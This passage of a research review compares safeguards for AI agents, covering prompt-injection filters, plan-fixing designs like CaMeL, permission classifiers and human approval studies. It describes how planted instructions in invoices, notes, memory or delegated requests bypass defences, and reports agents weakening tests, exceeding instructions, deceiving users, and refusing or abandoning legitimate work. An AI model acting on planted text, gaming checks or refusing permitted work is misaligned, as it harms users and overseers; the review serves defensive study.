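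The medical test also compared two tool designs, both without checks. In one, the agent composed its own web requests using two generic tools. In the other, it had eight tools, one for each operation that the records system offered. The specific tools reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 39 to 23 per cent with ordinary users, and from 78 to 62 per cent with users who tried to manipulate the agent. The agent completed 64 per cent of the ordinary tasks with the generic tools and 59 per cent with the specific ones. Better tool design thus prevented some violations but left many for checks to catch. The researchers did not test the generic tools with checks, so the results do not show whether checks would have made up for the looser design.

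These symbolic guardrails come closer to design when a firm builds them into the underlying system. The checks in the experiment applied only to the agent's tools, so another program with access to the airline's database could still cancel a flight that had already flown. If the airline put the rule in its reservation system, the rule would apply to every program and employee using that system and would remain in place if the airline replaced the agent.

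### Rules as instructions

Instructions can cover requirements that are too vague to write as code, but an agent may ignore them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, tested a careful version of this approach on Claude Code, a coding agent, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures. Each rule states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, an agent fixing a bug must not weaken a failing test to make it pass, unless the user asked it to change the test. The system loads only the rules relevant to the current instruction, and it does not block an agent that breaks one.

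Dai and Wang then ran the agent on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task was mostly legitimate work but included one step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0 to 26.7 per cent. The share of fully successful runs, in which the agent handled the bad step correctly and finished all the legitimate work it could, rose from 21.7 to 35.0 per cent. The rules added 2.5 per cent to the cost of a run.

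Three reviewers judged the effect of the rules in each of the 300 runs that used them. They recorded 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects. Some legitimate work was lost in 55 runs, 29 with a safety gain and 26 without. The main problem was that, after a rule applied, agents gave up on work they could have continued safely. The reviewers also found unnecessary refusals in 19.3 per cent of the runs with rules and in none of the runs without them.

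These results favour the rules, with two reservations. The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgements. Every task also contained a trap, so the experiment did not measure how much legitimate work the rules would block when nothing is wrong. The rules would also prevent fewer failures in ordinary work, where traps are rarer. Agents with the rules still behaved abnormally in more than a quarter of runs, so instructions are not a substitute for removing a dangerous permission.

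### Filters against planted instructions

Attackers are a harder test for a safeguard because they can respond to it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes the agent act against its user's wishes. An email or invoice might contain such text without the user knowing.

One defence is a filter that looks for planted instructions and removes them before the agent reads the material. Most such filters are model-based guardrails, in which a trained model judges, sometimes wrongly, whether an input or action is acceptable. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with other defences in simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks, using a fixed set of attacks and then attacks that adapted to the defended agent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

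| Defence | Type | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
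| ROPE | Limits on actions | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fixed attacks made the filters look much more effective than they were. PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. Progent, ROPE and CaMeL held up under adaptive attacks because they restrict what the agent can do and do not need to recognise hostile text. The success rate for adaptive attacks is sometimes lower than for fixed ones because it includes only newly written attacks, whereas a real attacker could use whichever kind worked.

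A filter can also get credit for stopping attacks that the model would have resisted without it. With no defence, only 0.3 per cent of the fixed attacks succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any filter would have seemed effective.

Filters cause a larger drop in completed work for a stronger model. DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5 per cent of legitimate tasks without a defence and 54.4 per cent with PIGuard, a drop of about two-fifths. The filter deletes sentences that look like planted instructions, and it deletes useful text along with them. This could be a particular problem for an invoice agent, since a genuine invoice contains instructions on whom to pay, how much and by when. Without the filter, the fixed attacks succeeded against this model in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but 8.2 per cent of the adaptive attacks still worked.

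Ma and colleagues ran most tests only once and do not rely on small differences between defences. Four of them also developed ROPE, so they have an interest in how it compares. But two had helped to develop PIGuard, so in reporting that filter's poor results they were not simply criticising a rival's work.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, has one of the strictest designs in these tests. It separates an agent's control flow (which actions it takes and in what order) from the untrusted data it handles. For example, if a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague, text in the notes should not change which actions the agent takes or their order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the design works.

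1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, requests a summary and emails it to the colleague.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no access to tools that take sensitive actions.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it can also check a security policy, such as a ban on sending private data to people who may not read it.

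If the notes contain a planted instruction to email someone else, that text may corrupt the summary, but it cannot add another email because the program was complete before any model read the notes. The data can influence which branch of the program runs, but only among branches the privileged model wrote in advance. In general agent terminology, the fixed program is a design measure and the policy check is a control.

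In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack they tried on GPT-4o-mini, but utility fell from 63.5 to 30.0 per cent. Another strict design, IsolateGPT, which keeps applications in separate sandboxes, also stopped every attack but left utility at 6.3 per cent. An agent that completes so little work gives attackers few opportunities, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

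Later tests show that the loss of utility depends heavily on the model. In AutoDojo, CaMeL reduced utility from 89.5 to 38.6 per cent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, but from 77.2 to 52.6 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini. *ToolFence* (2026) reports a fall from 66.3 to 43.1 per cent on Qwen3-max. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tasks differ between studies, so these figures do not give an exact trend, but they suggest that results from GPT-4o-mini overstate what a firm would lose with a current model.

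Most of the lost work came from committing to a program too early. An agent sometimes learns that it needs another step only after seeing the result of an earlier one. An ordinary agent can add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. For example, a CaMeL agent might open an invoice that refers to a credit note but have no step for fetching the note.

Fixed programs also produced wrong answers. When some agents could not find data for the requested machine or period, they returned data for a similar one. The program had no step to detect the substitution, so it continued with the wrong data. CaMeL also needs more documentation, because the privileged model needs the format of each tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to both benchmarks they used.

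### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. When one protected agent delegates work to another, it may include outside text in its request, and the second agent treats that text as coming from its own user. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents took this form. Success rates against these agents were 0.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 0.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 36.1 and 24.6 per cent for undefended agents. Passing data between agents separately from instructions reduced both rates to zero. In the maintenance tasks, this separation reduced utility by an average of 3.2 percentage points more than CaMeL alone did.

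The guarantee also depends on what the designers chose to trust. *ToolFence* reports that, with Qwen3-max, no attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDojo, the benchmark from which AutoDojo takes its main tasks, but between 10 and 35 per cent succeeded on three other benchmarks. Those three include attacks on the agent's stored memory and on the descriptions of its tools, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy when it writes its program. CaMeL still reduced the risk considerably, since 38 to 76 per cent of attacks succeeded against undefended agents.

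Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 attack attempts on an undefended GPT-5.5, so a firm might reasonably ask whether a strict design is still worth its drawbacks with newer models. However, the researchers used fixed attacks and warn against treating the result as general immunity. They cite a large public competition in which at least some attacks succeeded against every leading model. The case for a strict design is therefore strongest where one successful attack could do serious damage and the work follows a predictable sequence.

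A model's own caution can also make it less useful. In one of these benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 legitimate tasks even when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised features of a well-known security test, so it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

### Isolation and checks compared

The AgentSys experiments contain one of the few direct comparisons between design and control. As a design measure, AgentSys isolates each tool's output by sending it to a temporary worker agent that has no access to the main agent's conversation. Before the tool runs, the main agent specifies what information the worker should return, such as a list of names and email addresses. The worker extracts that information and returns it in a fixed format, so the raw output never reaches the main agent.

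AgentSys also uses a language model, called the validator, to check whether a worker's proposed action fits the user's request. The validator examines only actions that could change something, such as sending an email, and does not see the raw output. If it rejects an action, another model removes text that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with and without each part.

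| Arrangement | Legitimate tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither isolation nor controls | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Controls only | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Isolation and controls | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Isolation alone stopped more attacks than the controls alone, which suggests these controls could not replace the isolated design. But isolation alone reduced utility by about seven percentage points. Adding the controls restored the lost utility and stopped most of the remaining attacks. The combination stopped more attacks and had higher utility than either part alone.

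A control that acts only on risky steps can preserve more utility than one that acts on every step. Another version of AgentSys cleaned every tool output instead of waiting for the validator to reject an action. Only 0.2 per cent of attacks succeeded, but utility fell to 50.9 per cent because the cleaning also removed information that the tasks needed.

This is one experiment on a small, old model, and the researchers were testing their own system. They did not test the isolated design with every possible control, or an ordinary agent with strong outside controls. The experiment is good evidence that isolation and checks can complement each other, but it does not establish how much each would contribute in another system.

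### Checking where a value came from

Some newer defences let the agent change its plan but restrict the values it can use in sensitive actions. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain why this might let agents complete more legitimate tasks. Many such tasks depend on information from emails and files that an attacker could also use. Excluding those sources blocks legitimate work, but letting a model decide which text to trust may let an attack through.

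ROPE marks certain details of each consequential action, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive. At the start of a task, a model given only trusted information selects the permitted sources for each detail, such as the user's request, a sender whom the user named and the email system has authenticated, or a protected record. When the agent tries to act, ordinary code checks that the value appears in a permitted source. For example, if a supplier's bank account must come from the firm's vendor record, the agent cannot pay a different account listed on an invoice. The agent can still read anything and take its steps in any order.

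Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 per cent of these tasks without a defence and 36.7 per cent with ROPE, while the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent. The model completed only 18.3 per cent of tasks with DRIFT and 6.7 per cent with Progent, which both derive limits on the agent's actions from the user's request.

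ROPE's guarantee holds only if its rules are right and the systems that authenticate senders and protect records work. In the AutoDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, none of the attacks on banking tasks succeeded, but 15.2 per cent of the fixed attacks on messaging tasks did. ROPE also does not cover harm that can occur without a tool call, such as a misleading answer to the user.

*ToolFence* describes a stricter permission for payments. If a user asks the agent to pay a company $100, the agent receives permission to pay that company that amount once. This would also prevent the split payments in Forrester's example. If the agent needs an unanticipated permission, a separate model can review the request and grant it. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, the method reduced utility only from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent, and no attacks succeeded. In a benchmark of longer attacks, however, 29.4 per cent succeeded.

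The studies that introduce AgentSys, ROPE and ToolFence each report that their own method balances security and utility better than its rivals. Developers understand their own method best and may configure competing ones less well. Several groups have found that CaMeL substantially reduces utility, although some of these groups share members. Most of the evidence that newer designs avoid this loss comes from their own developers.

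### Defined and open-ended tasks

The type of task affects both security and utility. AutoDojo sorted users' requests by how much they left to outside material. Some requests specified everything, such as changing an address to one the user supplied. Others named the action but left a detail open, such as paying the bill in a particular file. The most open requests left even the action to outside material, such as doing everything on an online to-do list.

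With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the user specified everything, 31.1 per cent when the user left a detail open and 54.2 per cent when the user left the action open. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at 11 per cent or below in every group. It makes sense that attacks succeed more often on more open requests, because an agent told to follow a list cannot independently know which items belong on it. However, only four of the 57 tasks left the action open, so the evidence for that group is limited. The pattern did not appear in AgentDyn's daily-life tasks.

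Defences that limit actions also proved brittle on open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced utility from 66.7 to 63.2 per cent in AgentDojo, but from 46.7 to 6.7 per cent in AgentDyn, where tasks more often required steps that nobody could infer from the original request. AutoDojo did not test CaMeL in AgentDyn because it would have needed extensive policies for each environment. It cites an earlier study in which CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks with any model, and no attacks succeeded.

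Filters did no better on new kinds of task. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5.0 per cent of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 36.7 per cent without a defence, and 13.4 per cent of adaptive attacks still succeeded. A firm therefore cannot assume that a filter will be more flexible than a strict design, because either can fail badly on work that its developers did not test it on.

Narrow tasks with stated rules gave the best results. In the Carnegie Mellon review, five benchmarks for agents with a defined field of work state verifiable rules for the agent's general conduct, while none of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents do. The airline, car and medical agents completed at least as many tasks once code enforced their rules. Those experiments did not include planted instructions, so they do not show that such agents would resist every attack. But a defined job makes it much easier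 to decide which actions to forbid.

A firm can sometimes narrow a task without giving up the agent. If the agent is told to pay the bill in a file, the file can supply both the recipient and the amount. Restricting the payment tool to bank accounts in the firm's vendor records means the file can supply only the amount. A forged invoice might still cause an overpayment to a genuine supplier, but it could not send money to a stranger's account. The drawback is that a new supplier has to wait until someone has checked its details and added it to the records.

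## Experiments and usage data on human approval

Many organisations give an agent wide powers and ask a person to approve each consequential action. This works only if the person can recognise a harmful request among many harmless ones. The largest test of that ability comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing human approval with an automatic check.

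### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers approved or rejected the agent's commands in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

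The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89 per cent. Auto mode is a guardrail that uses a model, called a classifier, to judge each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

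Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, would produce this pattern. Some of the fall could have another cause, since testers who click quickly also get through more prompts. Fatigue cannot be the main problem, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start.

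### What people added to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
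| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would catch 943, or 89.6 per cent. Adding a person to the classifier therefore raises the detection rate by about half a percentage point. If people's misses were unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught 13.6 per cent of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16. They caught fewer, and if the sessions were independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in a hundred times. The most likely explanation is that some commands show no obvious signs of harm, so both people and the classifier miss them.

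This calculation assumes that the person still reviews every command. A reviewer who saw only a few high-stakes requests might pay more attention to each, but the experiment did not test that arrangement.

### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic built the classifier and published the results to explain a change to its own product. The testers also had little reason to protect a codebase that was not theirs, so developers working on their own live systems may well catch more than 13.6 per cent. Anthropic earlier wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

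The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In an earlier internal test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

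An independent test found much weaker protection when the limits of a request were unclear. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an earlier version of auto mode tasks such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81 per cent. Fifty-one of these were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode permits without running the classifier. The classifier examined the other 91 unsafe actions and allowed 64 of them. It also blocked 22 of 69 safe actions. Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous tasks and warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's. A clearly dangerous command is easier to detect than an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target, so a firm cannot apply the 89 per cent figure to its own agent without knowing which kind of error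 that agent tends to make.

More importantly for the choice between design and governance, the classifier is itself a control. Anthropic's experiment supports one control over another, but it had no group in which the agent lacked the means to do damage. The classifier would let through about 11 of 100 such commands, and each would run with whatever access the agent had. Removing the agent's credentials for a production database would protect that database from all 100.

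In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) draws a similar conclusion. He accepts that constant approval does not produce safe behaviour, but points to the remaining 11 per cent and wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step in running tests. He is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

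### How people use permission prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer would also approve most requests if most were safe.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that the placement of the checkpoint matters. Users usually know whether they want what a plan is meant to achieve, whereas a single command shows them only one technical step. However, people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a high rejection rate does not mean they are catching dangers. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later action. For example, a plan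 to "send the auditor this month's totals" does not show whether the agent will attach the right file.

Many users had already stopped reviewing some actions. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Some 5 per cent allowed any such command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as the Python interpreter, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Human approval is therefore brittle by the signs set out earlier, because it fails in ordinary use when people switch it off.

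*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions had run under automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to decide. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those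 in auto mode.

These percentages do not measure the risk of an ordinary session. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual and 3,000 automatic ones, the reported rates would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. Auto mode would then have the worse record despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little independent support.

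### What the reviewer can see

Better approval prompts help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example similar to the invoice agent. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. Even an attentive reviewer who sees only this request cannot know that it breaks the user's restriction.

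The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's rules. They divided the volunteers equally among four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
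| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The gap between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the session were unsafe and reviewers had no other task, whereas unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary work.

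Careful review also takes more time. At 200 requests a day, the median times imply about 54 minutes of work with the short description and 1 hour 50 minutes with the best display. A firm could more easily use the best display for a few payments a day than for every command a coding agent runs.

More detail can also hinder oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display increased their confidence, especially when they were wrong. People may do worse still when the agent is misleading them. In an experiment reported in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6 per cent of 303 participants noticed attacks in which a compromised agent deceived its user.

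### Rules that people set in advance

If people struggle to judge actions one at a time, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 adults from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One excessive action was reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

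One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model allowed 8 actions automatically and referred the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones, to the participant. The last group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved when prompted | Excessive actions blocked overall |
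|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The model in the second arrangement referred every excessive action, but participants then approved nearly half of them. A firm that refers suspicious actions to a person therefore cannot count each referral as a prevented harm. Some of these actions were welcome, which partly explains the approvals. When asked about every action, 88 per cent of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had requested it. The simulation also put no real money or data at risk.

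Written rules gave the weakest protection because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them during the day. Every attempt to read private information in the simulation was excessive, so "never" would have blocked them all without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. They could not have known this beforehand, and a broad category is hard to rule out entirely. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to how well the arrangement works.

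Yan's results lend some support to Whatcott's claim that somebody has to decide, before an agent starts, what it may do. They also show that a settings page does not get people to make that decision. An organisation may do better than these participants because it can study the task and write narrower rules, such as allowing payments only to known suppliers.

### Review when output doubles

Less human review does not always lead to visible harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to code). Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90 per cent of them.

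The number of reviewers did not grow as fast as the number of changes, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

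The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This counts against the view that quality collapses unless a person checks every change. But the reversion rate does not measure unnoticed defects, security incidents or code that has become harder to maintain. He and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of losing human review from the effects of more automated review and better models. The result applies best to work that a firm can undo, such as a code change.

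Other projects show a smaller shift. Across open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, a rate that had held steady since 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

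### Rules that require a human overseer

Lawmakers relied on human review well before AI agents became common. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms in government decisions. He found that people were mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies required, yet the policies made it easier to justify using faulty algorithms. An agency could point to the human overseer as a safeguard, and the overseer could take the blame that belonged to the agency or its vendor.

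Green wrote about software that advises officials, but the later experiments support the first part of his critique for agents that act, too. They do not test the second part, because none measured whether managers grant an agent more power when a person must approve its actions. Whatcott's warning that governance can make a shortcut feel responsible remains plausible but untested.

Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, instead want to improve the overseer's position. They extend Bainbridge's argument to agents, contending that supervising automation erodes the skills needed to supervise it. They ask developers to build in pauses that prompt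 deliberate thought, and employers to rotate reviewers, preserve their expertise and train them to notice fatigue. Their position paper does not measure how much these steps would help.

A firm can apply Green's test without waiting for a law. It can copy Anthropic's method by mixing harmless imitations of dangerous requests with the real ones its reviewers handle, and counting how many of the imitations the reviewers reject. If a bookkeeper supervising an invoice agent approves most of the fake changes to bank details, the firm has good reason to remove the agent's ability to make such changes.

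## Accounts by engineers who built and ran agents

Experiments on guardrails and reviewers cover short tasks, so they provide little evidence of how well a safeguard keeps working as the system around it grows. Engineers who work with agents for months can describe this. A professor has described building a product with coding agents, and Anthropic has described how it limits its own agents. Both give detailed accounts of how a safeguard failed and what replaced it. Neither had a comparison group, and both were judging their own work, so their accounts are weak evidence of how much safer the replacements were.

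### Twelve weeks of unread code

The case study by Davis and colleagues describes how one of them, a software engineering professor, built a system in 12 weeks that makes slides and other teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. US accessibility rules gave large public universities until April 2026 to comply, and he began in March, too late to write the software by hand. The government later extended the deadline by a year. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, about 420,000 lines for the product itself, and the professor read almost none of it. He wanted to test whether a project could maintain its quality without anyone inspecting the code.

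The professor kept 88 field notes, each on an episode he considered important, and the researchers compared them with the project's 18,662 recorded changes. In 35 episodes the lesson concerned controls, such as automatic tests that catch a failure, and in 20 it concerned architecture, which makes a failure impossible. For example, he restricted document repairs to a fixed list of actions, so that agents' code could not perform any others.

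These counts reflect what the professor chose to write down, and the researchers classified any mechanism with both features by its main function. The counts therefore don't show that controls were more useful than architecture.

### From agent auditors to fixed checks

The central episode is about boundaries within the program. Engineers divide a large program into components and decide which ones may use which others. An agent that ignores a boundary may still produce a working feature, but enough of these shortcuts make the program hard to change. Nobody was reading the code, so the engineers needed another way to enforce the boundaries.

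The professor first wrote the rules as instructions and assigned a group of agents to audit the other agents' work. When the program grew too long for an agent to consider at once, he divided it into zones for separate audits. The audits were expensive and their results erratic, and the code kept drifting from its intended structure.

He concluded that the underlying problem was the lack of a lasting description of that structure. He therefore made each zone an entry in a typed, machine-readable catalogue of components. Each entry records which files belong to the zone, what kind of boundary it has and which checks apply to it. At first the audit agents used the catalogue only to find where to look. But ordinary software could read it too, so he could introduce checks that give the same answer every time, and these replaced the audit agents zone by zone.

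Davis and colleagues classify this episode as architecture. However, the catalogue prevents nothing by itself, and many of the checks apply to code that an agent has already written, which makes them controls in the usual sense for agents. The design work let the professor replace a model's judgement with fixed rules. This fits the Carnegie Mellon finding that code can enforce a requirement only after somebody has stated it precisely.

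Agents also kept breaking rules that nobody had told them about, then spent time and computing power on repairs. The professor used the catalogue to build a tool that looks up the files a task will change and adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions before it starts. He kept fixed checks as well, because an agent can ignore instructions, and at high volume even a rare lapse is almost certain to happen. If each change had a one in a thousand chance of breaking a rule, 18,662 changes would produce about 19 violations.

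An OpenAI team reached a similar view of fixed rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand. A single long instruction file failed because it crowded out the task and went out of date. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until there was too much of it, then wrote more of their rules into automatic checks and had agents look for violations regularly. They also gave the program a strict layered structure, which Lopopolo says human teams usually postpone until they have hundreds of engineers.

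Unlike the professor, OpenAI's engineers had agents do almost all the reviewing. They also let most changes through with few blocking checks, because they found mistakes easy to correct. The professor and the engineers agree on fixed rules for a program's structure but disagree on whether agents make good reviewers. Lopopolo, whose employer sells the coding agent, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the structure will hold up over years.

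### The size of the supporting material

The professor's tests, checks, agent instructions and tools came to 1.16 million lines, or 2.75 times the size of the product code. They included 577 automatic checks written for the project. When a failure got past one mechanism, he added another. The largest group had 14 overlapping mechanisms to handle common failures between a coordinating agent and the agents working under it.

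Because Claude wrote this material too, it cost far less than its size suggests. The project cost about $60,000, including $50,000 for the professor's salary and $2,000 for Claude subscriptions. The ratio overstates how much extra material the agents required, because conventional projects also need tests and documentation. Davis and colleagues do not estimate how much of it a human team would have written.

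A greater concern is whether the checks were right. A fixed check can give the same wrong answer every time, and the professor was not reading the agents' code for mistakes. In April, people who used the documents reported that some had passed outside accessibility checkers but no longer conveyed the same meaning. He then built his own checks, based more closely on the accessibility standard. The professor accepted work that showed no sign of failure, so the account contains little about errors that neither a check nor a user noticed.

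### Controls discovered through failure

Davis and colleagues draw a theory from the case, which they call governance conversion. When agents work quickly, they expose weaknesses in a system. An engineer then decides whether a failure is an isolated mistake or a sign that a rule or structure is missing. If one is missing, the engineer adds a control or changes the architecture, and later agents work within narrower limits. The process does not end, because faster work reveals further kinds of failure.

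The professor had set some controls in advance, including checks against the accessibility standard and a record of why the software made each change. Davis and colleagues call such controls "necessary but not sufficient". The professor applied what he had learned to two later projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines. He made faster initial progress, but new kinds of failure still appeared in both.

This is evidence against a strict design-first view, in which a team settles everything before an agent starts. But the professor could learn from failures without much harm, because tests could reject a bad change before release and he could usually reverse one that got through. A failure costs much more when an invoice agent reveals a missing rule by paying a fraudster. A firm could still learn from failures by first running the agent on copies of old invoices with no payment tool, and adding the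 necessary limits before letting it handle money.

Agents also made the design easier to revise. The professor used them to rewrite the system's web interface, about 100,000 lines, in a different programming language in two days, and the project's checks found no defects. A team may therefore have less reason to get the software's internal structure right at the start. That reasoning does not apply to an agent's access to money or customer records, because a later redesign cannot undo earlier losses.

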